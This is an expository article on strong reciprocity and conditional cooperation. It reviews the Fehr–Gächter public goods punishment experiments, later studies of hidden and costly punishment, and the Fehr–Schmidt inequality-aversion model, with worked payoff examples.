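# The evolution of strong reciprocity and self-interested conditional cooperation: the Fehr–Gächter experiments and the models that followed

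## What strong reciprocity is and why it needs explaining

Strong reciprocity is a willingness to give up resources to reward people who cooperate, and to punish people who break a norm of cooperation or fairness, with no material benefit to oneself now or later. Economists introduced the idea in the late 1990s to help explain why people who are not close relatives cooperate in large groups. Ants and bees also cooperate in large numbers, but with relatives. Most of the evidence for strong reciprocity comes from laboratory games in which subjects play for real money. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, economists at the University of Zurich, ran the best known of these experiments.

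*Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) defines two forms of strong reciprocity. A person shows strong positive reciprocity by giving up resources to benefit someone who has benefited them, and strong negative reciprocity by giving up resources to punish someone who has withheld a benefit that a social norm required. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) illustrates the negative form with the American petrol queues of 1979, where motorists got into fistfights with drivers who pushed in, and somebody shot one queue-jumper dead. Drivers in such a queue will probably never meet again, so a fight wouldn't bring better treatment later. But a driver who forces a queue-jumper back also moves up one place, so self-interest could explain some of the fighting, which is one reason researchers turned to laboratory experiments.

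Writers in this field often call such behaviour altruistic, in a narrow sense. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, define altruism as any costly act that confers an economic benefit on others, whatever the actor feels. Someone who punishes a cheat purely out of rage is an altruistic punisher if the punishment costs money, earns the punisher nothing and leads the cheat to treat other people better.

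Biologists already had four theories of why an individual might make a sacrifice to help another. Kin selection favours helping relatives because they carry many of the helper's own genes. In reciprocal altruism, the helper makes a short-run sacrifice and expects to get more back in later encounters with the same partner. In indirect reciprocity, helping earns the helper a good reputation, and third parties who know of it are more willing to help them in turn. In costly signalling, generosity is easier for people with some hidden good quality, so being generous reveals that quality to possible mates and allies.

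In all four theories, the helper or the helper's genes can expect something back. A strong reciprocator also acts when no such return is available, as in a single encounter with a stranger that nobody else sees. Fehr and Henrich argue that the four theories can explain this behaviour only as a mistake, a habit from small ancestral groups that is misapplied to strangers. They reject that explanation, but others defend it.

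The name comes from Bowles and Gintis, two economists at the University of Massachusetts. Their paper *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (1998) contrasted strong reciprocity with "weak reciprocity", their label for all mutually beneficial cooperation that self-regarding preferences can explain. Many later writers cite a journal article that Gintis wrote alone, *Strong Reciprocity and Human Sociality* (2000), which reviewed the evidence and offered a simple evolutionary model. Fehr and Gächter contributed experiments and an account of how selfish people, conditional cooperators and punishers affect one another in a group, but they did not model how those types came to exist.

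### One game, two second movers

Fehr and Henrich use a Prisoner's Dilemma to distinguish strong reciprocators from reciprocal altruists. Two anonymous people play it once, in sequence. Player A cooperates or defects, and Player B sees what A did before choosing. If both cooperate, each earns 5; if both defect, each earns 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 7.

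If A has cooperated, B can get 7 by defecting or 5 by cooperating. A reciprocal altruist defects, because there is no later round in which A could return the favour. A strong reciprocator cooperates, giving up 2 so that A gets 5 instead of nothing. If A has defected, B gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, and both types defect. The two types therefore behave differently only when A has cooperated.

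That difference can give a selfish A a reason to cooperate. Defecting gives A 2 for certain, because either type of B will defect in reply. Cooperating gives A 5 if B is a strong reciprocator and 0 otherwise, so A expects to earn more by cooperating if A thinks that more than 40 percent of second movers are strong reciprocators. Fehr and Henrich report that in experiments with a version of the game in which players choose how much to cooperate, typically 40 to 60 percent of second movers give more when they have received more. A similar proportion often give nothing whatever the first mover does.

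The game provides little evidence of negative reciprocity, because a self-interested player would also defect on a defector. Observing costly punishment requires a game in which retaliation costs the player money. Fehr and Henrich's example is the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a split of a fixed sum and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deprive the proposer of 8. In industrialised societies, responders are very likely to reject offers below 20 percent of the sum.

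### The public goods game

Hunting parties, food sharing and warfare involve more than two people, and a group has a problem that a pair does not: it is hard to withhold the benefit from the one member who did nothing. Experimenters study this with the public goods game. In Fehr and Gächter's version each of *n* players receives *y* tokens and decides, at the same time as the others, how many to put into a common project. Call player *i*'s contribution *g*ᵢ. Then

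payoff of player *i* = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *a* × (total contributions of all *n* players), where 0 < *a* < 1 < *na*.

The conflict arises because *a* is below 1 while *na* is above 1, so a token put into the project returns less than a token to its contributor but more than a token to the group as a whole. Fehr and Gächter used groups of four players, with 20 tokens each and *a* = 0.4. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor a net 0.6, while each of the other three players gains 0.4, and the group receives 1.6 in total.

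If every player either contributes everything or keeps everything, there are five possible outcomes.

| Contributors in the group | Tokens to each contributor | Tokens to each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Four contributors earn 32 tokens each, against 20 each if nobody contributes, so everyone prefers the top row of the table to the bottom one. But if one of the four stops contributing, that player's earnings rise from 32 to 44 and the other three's fall from 32 to 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player who switches from contributing to free riding gains 12 tokens (the 20 kept, less the 8 that those tokens would have returned). Game theorists call free riding a dominant strategy in this game because it is best for the individual whatever the others choose.

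Fehr and Gächter's subjects paid to punish other players in one-shot interactions, and contributions rose steeply when punishment was possible. If everyone were selfish, the option to punish should have made no difference. A selfish player would never punish, because it costs money and brings no later benefit, and a free rider who knew this would have no reason to contribute more.

### Conditional cooperation from taste and from calculation

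Many people in these games are conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperate more when others do. The term describes their behavior but not the reasons for it. There are at least two such reasons, and much of the argument over strong reciprocity is about how to distinguish them.

The first is preference. Some people would rather match a cooperative partner than exploit one, even at a material loss. Fehr and Fischbacher explain how this changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players prefer mutual cooperation to getting away with defection, each will cooperate as long as each expects the other to. Mutual defection remains possible, and the players' beliefs about each other determine which outcome occurs. The preference need not be generous. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found that many people want to contribute somewhat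 less than others do, and that this lag drives the decline in contributions over time.

The other reason is calculation. In a repeated game with the same payoffs as before, A and B play again with probability *p* after each round, and A responds to any defection by defecting forever. A selfish B who always cooperates can expect 5/(1 − *p*) in total. A selfish B who defects now gets 7 in this round and 2 in every later one, for an expected total of 7 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating yields more whenever *p* is above 0.4. Fehr and Henrich give the general threshold as *t*/(*c* − *d* + *t*), where *c* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *d* the payoff from mutual defection and *t* the extra gain from cheating a cooperator. Their formula is for the version in which both players move at once, but it also applies to the second mover here.

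At *p* = 0.9, a selfish B and a B who likes to match both cooperate with a cooperative A and stop when A stops, so an observer with a complete record of their moves could not tell them apart. Punishment makes the two types equally hard to distinguish. In the public goods game, a selfish player who expects to lose more than 12 tokens for free riding will contribute all 20, and so will a committed reciprocator.

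Experimenters can separate the motives by removing future interactions and observers and seeing who still cooperates. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which subjects could help others at a cost, but only half of the subjects could build a reputation by doing so. Subjects who could build a reputation helped in 74 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for those who could not. Helping with no reputation to gain is hard to explain as self-interested calculation, but the doubled rate when reputation was available suggests that such calculation also matters, probably in many of the same people.

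Conditional cooperation differs from weak reciprocity, which by Bowles and Gintis's 1998 definition has to make sense for a self-regarding person. Conditional cooperation may or may not. Anomaly (2020), in *Good People / Moral Enhancement*, writes as though the two were the same. It is safer to speak of a self-interested conditional cooperator when the person cooperates for the payoff, and to say so when the motive is a taste for cooperating.

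### Why evolution should remove the trait

Strong reciprocity is a puzzle for evolutionary theorists because strong reciprocators appear to do worse than everyone else, and in an evolutionary model types that do worse become rarer.

Fitness, in such models, is a type's rate of reproduction. Bowles and Gintis define it as the number of copies an individual leaves, minus one, so that a type with a fitness of 0.1 grows by a tenth each generation and a type with a fitness of −0.1 shrinks by a tenth. The copies need not be children. In the account that Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, gives of the replicator dynamic, the standard rule for such change, people move with some probability in each period towards whatever behaviour is paying better. Low-payoff behaviour can also handicap its bearers biologically, so that others replace them. Imitation and inheritance push the same way.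 If a share *p* of the population belongs to one type and the rest to another, the share changes in each period by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (payoff of the first type − payoff of the second) × a scaling factor.

Once everyone is the same type, the mix of types stops changing because there is nobody different to copy. A given gap in payoffs has the most effect on the mix when the two types are about equally common.

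In the public goods game, selection can remove contributors quickly. Suppose a large population is sorted at random into groups of four, half the population contributes everything and half nothing, and each type leaves successors in proportion to the tokens it earns. Initially, contributors average 20 tokens and free riders 32. Contributors fall from 50 percent of the population to 38 percent after one generation, then to 27, 17 and 9 percent over the next three. The average payoff also falls, from 26 tokens towards 20, but this doesn't slow the decline, because the change in each type's share depends only on relative payoffs.

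A stable equilibrium is a mix of types that returns after a small disturbance. A population of only free riders is stable because a lone contributor earns 8 tokens while the average free rider earns about 20, so the contributor soon vanishes. A single free rider in a population of contributors earns 44 tokens and multiplies, so that population is unstable. Bowles and Gintis describe, and then argue against, the usual view that strong reciprocity can neither invade a population that lacks it nor last in a stable equilibrium. A model may solve one of these problems without solving the other.

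Punishment can give free riders a reason to contribute, but it can also leave the punisher with less than anyone else in the group. In the earlier group of three contributors and one free rider, suppose one contributor spends 5 tokens to take 15 from the free rider (the three-to-one rate is only for illustration). The free rider ends with 29 tokens, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. The punisher ends with 19, and the two contributors who did not punish have 24 each.

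If the free rider does reform after a one-shot interaction, the gain goes to strangers, with each other member of the free rider's next group receiving 8 tokens. If the same four people stayed together, the punisher would recover the 5 tokens spent on punishment in a single round, and self-interest might be enough to explain the punishment. But even in a lasting group, the two contributors who did not punish would gain the same 8 tokens without paying anything.

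People who contribute to the common project but leave enforcement to others are second-order free riders. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, explain that punishment is itself a public good. Those who withhold it earn more than those who provide it, so punishers become rarer even in a population where everybody contributes. Once punishers are scarce, free riders again earn more than contributors, and cooperation breaks down. Punishing the non-punishers raises the same problem again, because doing so also lowers the punisher's payoff.

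Henrich and Boyd found the existing solutions unconvincing. Some theorists assumed that a state does the punishing, which cannot explain how punishment began before there were states or how it persists in small societies where the state has little influence. Others assumed that people lose nothing by punishing, but the problem returns if they lose even a little. A few assumed an endless chain in which people punish those who don't punish, then punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on, but Henrich and Boyd doubted that anyone behaves like that.

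Their own analysis shows that the punisher's handicap varies a great deal. When nearly everyone cooperates and nearly everyone punishes, the only people left to punish are those who defect by mistake. If each of *N* group members makes this mistake with a small probability *e*, and each act of punishment costs *φ*, a punisher earns roughly *N* × *e* × *φ* less than a second-order free rider. With 30 members, a 1% chance of a mistake and a cost of 1 token, the difference is 0.3 tokens a round. A contributor in Fehr and Gächter's game gives up 12 tokens a round by not free riding, however few free riders there are.

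## The Fehr–Gächter punishment experiments

In January and February 1996, 112 students played the public goods game in a computer laboratory at the University of Zurich, for ten periods with a chance to punish one another and ten periods without. Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether contributors would pay to punish free riders when they could expect nothing in return, and whether potential free riders would expect punishment and contribute more. They published the results in 2000 and followed them in 2002 with a second experiment, which had stricter rules about who could meet whom. Other economists have since altered the design to find out why people punish.

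### How the 2000 study worked

Fehr and Gächter recruited students from many fields other than economics by posting letters to their homes, so that few would know each other. A session lasted about two hours, and subjects earned 41 Swiss francs on average (about 32 US dollars). The instructions used neutral words, such as "project" for what subjects contributed to and "points" for what they distributed.

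Forty of the subjects played as Partners, in ten groups of four that stayed together throughout. The other 72 played as Strangers and joined a new, randomly drawn group of four in every period. Everyone played both with and without punishment, so Fehr and Gächter could compare the same people under both conditions. Three of the five sessions began with punishment and two began without it, which allowed them to check whether the order mattered. Subjects knew that the condition they were in would last exactly ten periods, but learned of the second condition only when the first was over.

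In the punishment condition, each period had a second stage. Subjects saw what each of the other three had contributed and could give each of them up to ten points. Each point reduced the target's first-stage earnings by 10 percent. The first two points given to any one person cost the punisher 1 token each, the next two cost 2 tokens each, and so on up to 5 tokens each for the ninth and tenth, so giving someone all ten cost 30 tokens.

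Suppose three members contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the free rider 4.4. Three points leave the free rider with 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. A contributor who gives all three points alone pays 4 tokens. If each of the three contributors gives one point, each pays only 1 token, but they had no way to arrange this.

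Subjects never learned who the other group members were. The screen always showed a subject's own contribution in the first column and the other three in random order, so even a Partner could not tell in period 4 who had contributed nothing in period 3. Subjects learned how many punishment points they had received in total, but not who had assigned them or how many points others had received. As a result, nobody could develop an individual reputation, even in groups that stayed together.

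If all subjects were selfish and rational, and knew this about each other, they would contribute nothing in either condition, even as Partners. Nobody would punish or contribute in period ten, because there would be nothing left to gain. Since punishing in period nine couldn't change what happened in period ten, it would be pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

### What happened to contributions

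These are the mean contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| Groups | All periods, without punishment | All periods, with punishment | Final period, without punishment | Final period, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten periods until 75 percent of Strangers and 53 percent of Partners were contributing nothing. With punishment, contributions held steady among Strangers and rose among Partners, 82.5 percent of whom contributed all their tokens in the final period. Eight of the ten Partner groups averaged more than 19 tokens in that period, and the other two averaged 13.5 and 10.5.

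Strangers never settled on a common contribution level. Their most frequent contribution in the final period was 15 tokens, and only 14 percent of them chose it. Because the game ended after period ten, Partners and Strangers faced the same choices and payoffs in that period, yet Partners contributed 6 tokens more. Fehr and Gächter attributed the difference to shared history, which gave Partners a basis for judging what the others would do.

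In the Stranger session that began without punishment, contributions had fallen to about 2 tokens by period 10. They jumped in period 11, when punishment became possible, and reached 13 tokens by period 20. In the sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as it ended. Restarting the game can't alone explain the jump, because the subjects who lost the option to punish also restarted and contributed less. Subjects who moved into the punishment condition raised their contributions before anyone had punished them, so many of them must have expected punishment. Fehr and Gächter point out that this is a problem for theories in which selfish people learn only from their own past earnings.

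The punishment condition also let subjects see each individual's contribution, while the condition without punishment showed them only the group's total. To test whether people contributed more simply because others could see what they did, Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions in which subjects saw individual contributions but could not punish. Contributions were no different from those in the main sessions without punishment.

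### Whom people punished

The further a person's contribution fell below the average of the other three, the more punishment they received. Partners who fell short by 14 tokens or more received 6.8 points on average, losing about two thirds of their earnings. That loss would leave a lone free rider who had earned 44 tokens with 14. People who contributed close to the average received far fewer points. Those who contributed more than the average also received few, and how much more they contributed made no significant difference.

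Fehr and Gächter also ran a regression to estimate how much each factor affected punishment with the others held constant. Each extra token of shortfall brought another 0.24 punishment points for Strangers and 0.42 for Partners. These figures show roughly whether free riding still paid. Keeping back one more token gained 0.6 tokens before punishment. For a Stranger with about the average first-stage earnings of 27 tokens, the extra 0.24 points cost 0.65 tokens, so holding back lost a little money. For a Partner with the average of 30 tokens, the extra punishment cost about 1.25 tokens, twice the gain. A purely selfish person who knew these odds would have contributed about as much as the others did.

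Between 60 and 70 percent of the punishment went from a higher contributor to a lower one. Some of the rest went to people who had contributed more than the average, possibly because the punishers wanted revenge or wanted to earn more than the others.

Because punishment depended on how a contribution compared with the group average, subjects might have been punishing people for being different rather than for contributing little. The weak response to unusually high contributions counts against that reading. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) tested the question by varying the proportions of cooperators and defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that people punished defection rather than nonconformity. However, that experiment used pairs, and most of the evidence for a conformity motive comes from public goods games, where larger groups may put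 more pressure on people to conform. The link between punishment and the size of the offence may also be limited to the laboratory. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) found no such link in a field experiment.

Most subjects responded to punishment by contributing more. Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in which Partners received points after contributing less than their full 20 tokens. In 89 percent of these cases the Partner contributed more in the next period, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. Among Strangers there were 368 such cases, and contributions rose in 78 percent of them, by an average of 3.8 tokens. Some of these increases might have happened anyway, since a person who has just contributed unusually little is likely to contribute more next time. But that doesn't explain why contributions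 jumped immediately when punishment became possible.

### Ruling out a second meeting

The Partners' behaviour is poor evidence of altruistic punishment, because a Partner who gets a free rider to contribute more soon recovers the cost of punishing in later periods. The prediction that selfish Partners would never punish assumes that all Partners are selfish and know this about each other, but real subjects may well doubt that everyone else is selfish.

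Strangers had much less to gain from punishing, but they could still gain something. Each session had 24 subjects, so the chance of meeting the same three people again in the next period was about 1 in 1,800, but the chance of meeting one particular member of that group was 3 in 23, or 13 percent. Somebody who punished a free rider in period 1 could expect to meet that person about once more in the remaining nine periods. If the free rider contributed 3.8 tokens more from then on, each person grouped with the free rider would gain 1.5 tokens a period. With a 13 percent chance of being one of them, the punisher could expect to gain about 0.2 tokens a period, or 1.8 over the nine periods, which would pay for one punishment point but not two.

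Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two further sessions with "Perfect Strangers", who played six periods with punishment and then six without. No two subjects met more than once in either condition, and the subjects knew this. Contributions seemed slightly lower than among ordinary Strangers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Subjects punished low contributors as heavily as before, even in the final period, so the hope of meeting the same free rider again evidently did not drive the punishment.

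The 2002 experiment used the same kind of matching. *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund's 2007 review of research on punishment and cooperation, describes six rounds with punishment and six without, in groups that changed so that nobody met the same person twice. The price of punishment was simpler than in 2000, as each token spent took 3 from the target. The experiment in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) later used the same rate. Contributions again fell without punishment and rose with it, and most of the punishment went to low contributors.

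In Fehr and Gächter's 2000 experiment, punishment brought only the Partners close to full contribution, while the Strangers levelled off at around 60 percent. Punishment stopped cooperation among the Strangers from collapsing, but they still earned well below what the group could have earned. Sigmund therefore overstates the result when he writes that punishment quickly brings contributions to almost 100 percent, whether or not groups stay together.

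According to Sigmund, this punishment looks altruistic because the matching ensures that only people other than the punisher can benefit if the free rider reforms. "Altruistic" here describes the effects of the act and does not imply that subjects punish out of concern for the free rider's next group.

### Anger as the motive

Fehr and Gächter thought subjects punished because they were angry. They drew on the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, who had argued that emotions make threats credible. A calculating person may threaten to punish and then decide it isn't worth the money, but an angry person will punish anyway. If free riders know this, they have a reason to contribute.

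To test the idea, Fehr and Gächter used a questionnaire to ask 33 people who had not taken part in the experiment to imagine that they had contributed 16 francs to a project, that two others had contributed 14 and 18, and that a fourth had contributed 2. The respondents then imagined running into the fourth person and rated their own anger and annoyance from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The mean rating was 5.7. In another version, the respondent had contributed 5 francs, the two others 3 and 7, and the fourth person still 2, and the mean rating was 3.8. The free rider contributed the same amount in both versions, so the anger depended on how far that amount fell below everyone else's.

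The questionnaire also asked people to imagine being the free rider. The anger they expected from the others averaged 6.3 when the others had contributed 14, 16 and 18 francs, slightly more than people reported in the first version, and 4.2 when the others had contributed little.

The questionnaire answers match the behaviour in the laboratory in several ways. Mostly, higher contributors punished lower ones, and they punished more when the gap was bigger. An expectation that free riding makes others angry would also explain why contributions jumped before anyone had received a punishment point. But the respondents were imagining a situation, and they were not the people who did the punishing. Although anger and punishment both vary with the shortfall in contributions, the questionnaire doesn't show that the angriest subjects punished most, or that calmer ones would have kept their money.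 In the 2002 study, Fehr and Gächter again concluded that negative emotions towards free riders motivate the punishment.

Anger explains what triggers the punishment, but not why people would have evolved an emotion that makes them act at a loss to themselves. Fehr and Gächter distinguished these two questions and did not try to answer the second in this work.

### Punishment that the target does not see

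Even when no two subjects meet twice, they may have reasons to punish besides anger. They may want to make free riders contribute more to their future groups. They may also hope that punished free riders will punish others in turn, until all the subjects contribute more and the original punisher gains. Or they may be confused and treat a single encounter as part of a long relationship, as encounters in ordinary life often are.

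All of these motives require the free rider to find out about the punishment. Fudenberg and Pathak therefore tested whether people still punish when the punishment is hidden. They recruited 132 subjects in Boston and used Fehr and Gächter's groups of four, 20 tokens and return from the project, with new groups in every period. In two sessions subjects learned after each period how much punishment they had received. In the other four they learned only the total, after ten periods. If people punish to change behaviour, they should punish less when the target will find out too late to change.

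On average over the ten periods, the share of subjects who punished somebody was about 13 percentage points higher when punishment was hidden than when it was visible, and they spent slightly more on it. Hidden punishment was also more closely tied to low contributions. Someone who contributed 10 tokens less than the rest of the group lost about 3 extra tokens when punishment was visible and 6.6 when it was hidden. Holding back 10 tokens gained 6, so free riding was still profitable in the visible sessions but slightly unprofitable in the hidden ones.

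Contributions were also higher when punishment was hidden, at 60 to 65 percent of the endowment, compared with 35 to 45 percent when it was visible. Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that people correctly expected free riders to be punished, and that fear of punishment was enough to make them contribute.

On any reading of Fudenberg and Pathak's data, hiding the punishment did not cause a fall, but the increase is less certain. Only 44 subjects played with visible punishment, in two sessions. One of these sessions took place on the same day as a hidden-punishment session, and contributions in the two were similar and lower than in all the other sessions. The overall difference may therefore partly reflect which subjects happened to attend each session. Fudenberg and Pathak had no explanation for an increase.

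The result makes it unlikely that subjects were mainly trying to teach free riders a lesson, for their own benefit or for anyone else's. Most groups played a second set of ten periods with nothing after it, and people punished about as often in that set as in the first. Their punishment is therefore hard to explain by a hope that the total revealed after ten periods would improve behaviour in the next ten. Nearly a third of the subjects still punished somebody in the final period. Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people enjoy punishing, where "enjoy" includes acting on anger and a desire for retribution.

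That conclusion is compatible with strong reciprocity, whose definition excludes material rewards but not satisfaction. But it makes "altruistic" a less apt description of the motive. Punishment benefits others through the general expectation that free riders will suffer, and each punisher adds to that expectation only when people find out. A hidden fine can't change its target's behavior during the game, so it helps nobody in the target's next group. Fudenberg and Pathak's subjects still paid to impose hidden fines, as people would if they simply wanted free riders to lose money.

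Hiding the punishment tests what people are trying to achieve by punishing, but not where their desire to punish came from. Anger at free riders could still be a habit from small ancestral groups that people carry over to strangers.

### How much the price matters

Even angry people consider what it costs to punish. In *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, Egas and Riedl varied both how much a punisher paid and how much the target lost. Cooperation held up only when punishment cost the punisher little and the target a lot. They concluded that the decision to punish combines emotion with a weighing of costs and benefits. Fudenberg and Pathak cite their work as evidence that people generally punish more when each token spent does more damage, and that the opportunity to punish can't sustain cooperation when each token does too little.

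The Zurich subjects could punish at a favourable rate. In the 2002 study, each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. In the 2000 study, the first point against a lone free rider cost the punisher 1 token and the free rider 4.4, but later points were less favourable. The ninth point against a free rider with 44 tokens cost the punisher more than it took away, as did the fifth against a subject in the Stranger treatment with the average of 27 tokens. Because the first few points still cost the punisher less than the target in both cases, Fehr and Gächter's results do not establish that people will uphold cooperation when punishment costs them as much as it costs the offender, as it might in a fight.

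The price of punishment also affects how cooperation spreads from one person to the next. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (2019) analysed five versions of a public goods experiment with different costs and impacts of punishment. In all five, people adjusted their contributions to what they saw others contribute, but the punishment available affected how far this influence spread and how long it lasted.

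Egas and Riedl's finding rules out the idea that people punish free riders whatever it costs. It does not show that punishers were seeking profit, because even the cheapest punishment earns them no money in a one-shot interaction. People buy less of most things when the price rises, and the same could be true of revenge. But if people punish less when the price rises, punishment can protect cooperation only where punishers can harm free riders while giving up little themselves.

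## How a few punishers can make selfish people cooperate

Anger may explain why some of the Zurich subjects paid to punish, but not why people who seemed to care only about their own earnings began to contribute. Fehr and Gächter found that 53 percent of Strangers and 20 percent of Partners contributed nothing in more than five of their ten periods without punishment. When punishment was possible, these same subjects contributed 10 to 12 tokens more on average. Their explanation is that a group contains different types of people, and that the rules of the game determine which type shapes how the rest behave.

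### Selfish players, conditional cooperators and punishers

Fehr and Gächter assumed a mix of selfish players, conditional cooperators and punishers, who strongly dislike contributing when others do not. They inferred this mix from earlier experiments and did not sort their own subjects into types. Later researchers have tried to measure the share of each type.

Without punishment, selfish players contribute nothing, and conditional cooperators cut back when they find that others give little. A player who would punish free riders can respond only by withholding contributions too. This hurts the members who contributed as much as it hurts the free riders, and it leaves free riding as profitable as before. So contributions fall towards zero even if most of the group would have liked to cooperate.

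When punishment is allowed, a player can take tokens from the free rider alone. Selfish players who expect to be punished for free riding contribute to avoid it, which makes them self-interested conditional cooperators. The other conditional cooperators now see them contributing and do the same. Only the selfish players need the threat of punishment, and a small part of the group can provide it.

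### What it takes to deter a free rider

When the other three members contribute everything, it takes three punishment points to make free riding unprofitable. Two points leave the free rider with 35.2 tokens, still more than the 32 they would earn by contributing everything. One point makes it unprofitable to hold back up to 5 tokens, and two points make it unprofitable to hold back up to 13.

If the three contributors share the punishment points, they can deter a free rider for 1 token each. A lone punisher pays 4 tokens and ends with 20, while each second-order free rider, who contributes but leaves the punishing to someone else, ends with 24.

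Punishment deters a selfish player only if the player expects it. Suppose a player thinks that free riding will bring either three punishment points or none. Free riding gains 12 tokens and three points would cost 13.2, so the player must be at least 91 percent sure of being punished to be deterred. If the possible punishment is six points, a 46 percent chance is enough. Harsh punishment can therefore deter selfish players even when they are unsure whether their group contains a punisher.

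A threat that works costs the punisher nothing, because there is nobody to punish, but people have to find it credible.

### Inequality aversion and the cost of being behind

A formal version of this account came from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They assumed that some people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser extent, dislike earning more. For player *i* in a group of *n*,

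*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Here *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s utility, a measure of how much the player likes the outcome, and *x*ᵢ is the money the player earns. Each sum runs over the other players *j*, who earn *x*ⱼ. The first sum adds up how far the others are ahead of player *i*, and αᵢ is the weight the player puts on being behind. The second adds up how far they are behind player *i*, and βᵢ is the weight the player puts on being ahead.

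For a selfish player, α and β are both zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is less than 1, because a person with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead over someone else. They put no upper limit on α. They leave out people who enjoy being ahead, whose β would be negative, although they believe such people exist.

Suppose three fair-minded players in a Fehr–Gächter group contribute equally, the fourth player contributes nothing and nobody can punish. If one of the three holds back a token, that player earns 0.6 tokens more. The player is also 1 token less far behind the free rider, which is worth α/3, and 1 token ahead of each of the other two contributors, which costs 2β/3. The change in utility is

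0.6 + α/3 − 2β/3.

This is always positive, since α is at least as large as β and β is below 1. Each of the three prefers to hold back, however much they care about fairness.

Let *a* again be the return on a contributed token, and suppose that *a* + β is less than 1 for *k* of the *n* players. These players contribute nothing whatever the others do. Fehr and Schmidt prove that nobody contributes in equilibrium if *k*/(*n* − 1) is greater than *a*/2. With four players and a return of 0.4, one such player is enough to prevent all contributions.

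Everyone contributing is an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing behaviour alone, if and only if all four players have a β of at least 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from ultimatum games that about 40 percent of people do, so a randomly drawn group of four has a less than 3 percent chance of meeting this condition. The estimate fits fairly well with 12 earlier experiments without punishment, in which 73 percent of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final period.

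### When a minority can enforce full contribution

Now let players punish, and let *c* be the price of taking one token from somebody else. Suppose that *n*′ members of the group are what Fehr and Schmidt call "conditionally cooperative enforcers" and that all the others are completely selfish. Full contribution is an equilibrium if every enforcer meets two conditions:

*a* + β ≥ 1, and

*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*n*′ − 1)(α + β)].

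The condition on β makes an enforcer willing to contribute when everyone else does, and the condition on *c* makes the enforcer willing to punish someone who doesn't contribute.

Fehr and Schmidt put *c* at about 0.2 for the Zurich experiment. In a group with one enforcer (α = 2, β = 0.6) and three selfish players, the right-hand side of the second condition is 2/9, or about 0.22, so the condition holds. If one selfish player contributes nothing, the enforcer spends 5 tokens to remove 25, which leaves the two with equal earnings.

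| | Free rider's tokens | Enforcer's tokens | Tokens of each other contributor | Enforcer's utility if α = 2 | Enforcer's utility if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer does not punish | 44 | 24 | 24 | 10.7 | 17.3 |
| Enforcer punishes | 19 | 19 | 24 | 12.3 | 15.7 |

An enforcer with an α of 2 would rather lose 5 tokens by punishing than stay 20 tokens behind the free rider. The free rider would end up with 19 tokens instead of the 32 from contributing, so all three selfish players contribute and the enforcer never has to punish. A lone enforcer punishes only if α is above 1.5, so one with an α of 1 would let the free rider go. But two enforcers with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 can punish the free rider together, partly because each then falls behind only one second-order free rider.

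In the game without punishment, a strong dislike of earning less than others therefore leads fair-minded people to stop contributing as soon as somebody exploits them. When they can punish, the same dislike leads them to punish the exploiter instead.

Fehr and Schmidt used their estimates from ultimatum games to calculate that 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four would contain enough enforcers. They assumed that everybody with a high α also has a high β. They described the result as a rough match for the share of Partners who contributed everything in the final period, which was about 80 percent.

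They also simplified the price of punishment, which in Zurich rose with each pair of points. At those prices, a lone enforcer facing a free rider with 44 tokens would never assign a third point. That point costs the enforcer 2 tokens and takes 4.4 from the free rider, so it narrows the gap between them by 2.4 tokens but puts the enforcer another 2 tokens behind each of the other two contributors. The total inequality to the enforcer's disadvantage therefore rises, whatever the enforcer's α. Two points would still leave the free rider with 35.2 tokens, so the threat fails. If groups that depend on a lone enforcer no longer count, the 61 percent falls to 52 percent at most.

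Even a group with enough enforcers may not cooperate, because everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. If one player contributes and three free ride, each free rider earns 28 tokens and would earn 16 by contributing. Making free riding less profitable than contributing would take five punishment points per free rider, at a cost of 9 tokens. Punishing all three would therefore cost the contributor 27 tokens, but he earns only 8. The threat of punishment can deter a single free rider, but not a group in which nobody else contributes. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contribution because it is the obvious outcome that is both equal and best for the group. Most Partners did, but Strangers, who had no shared history, never settled on a common level.

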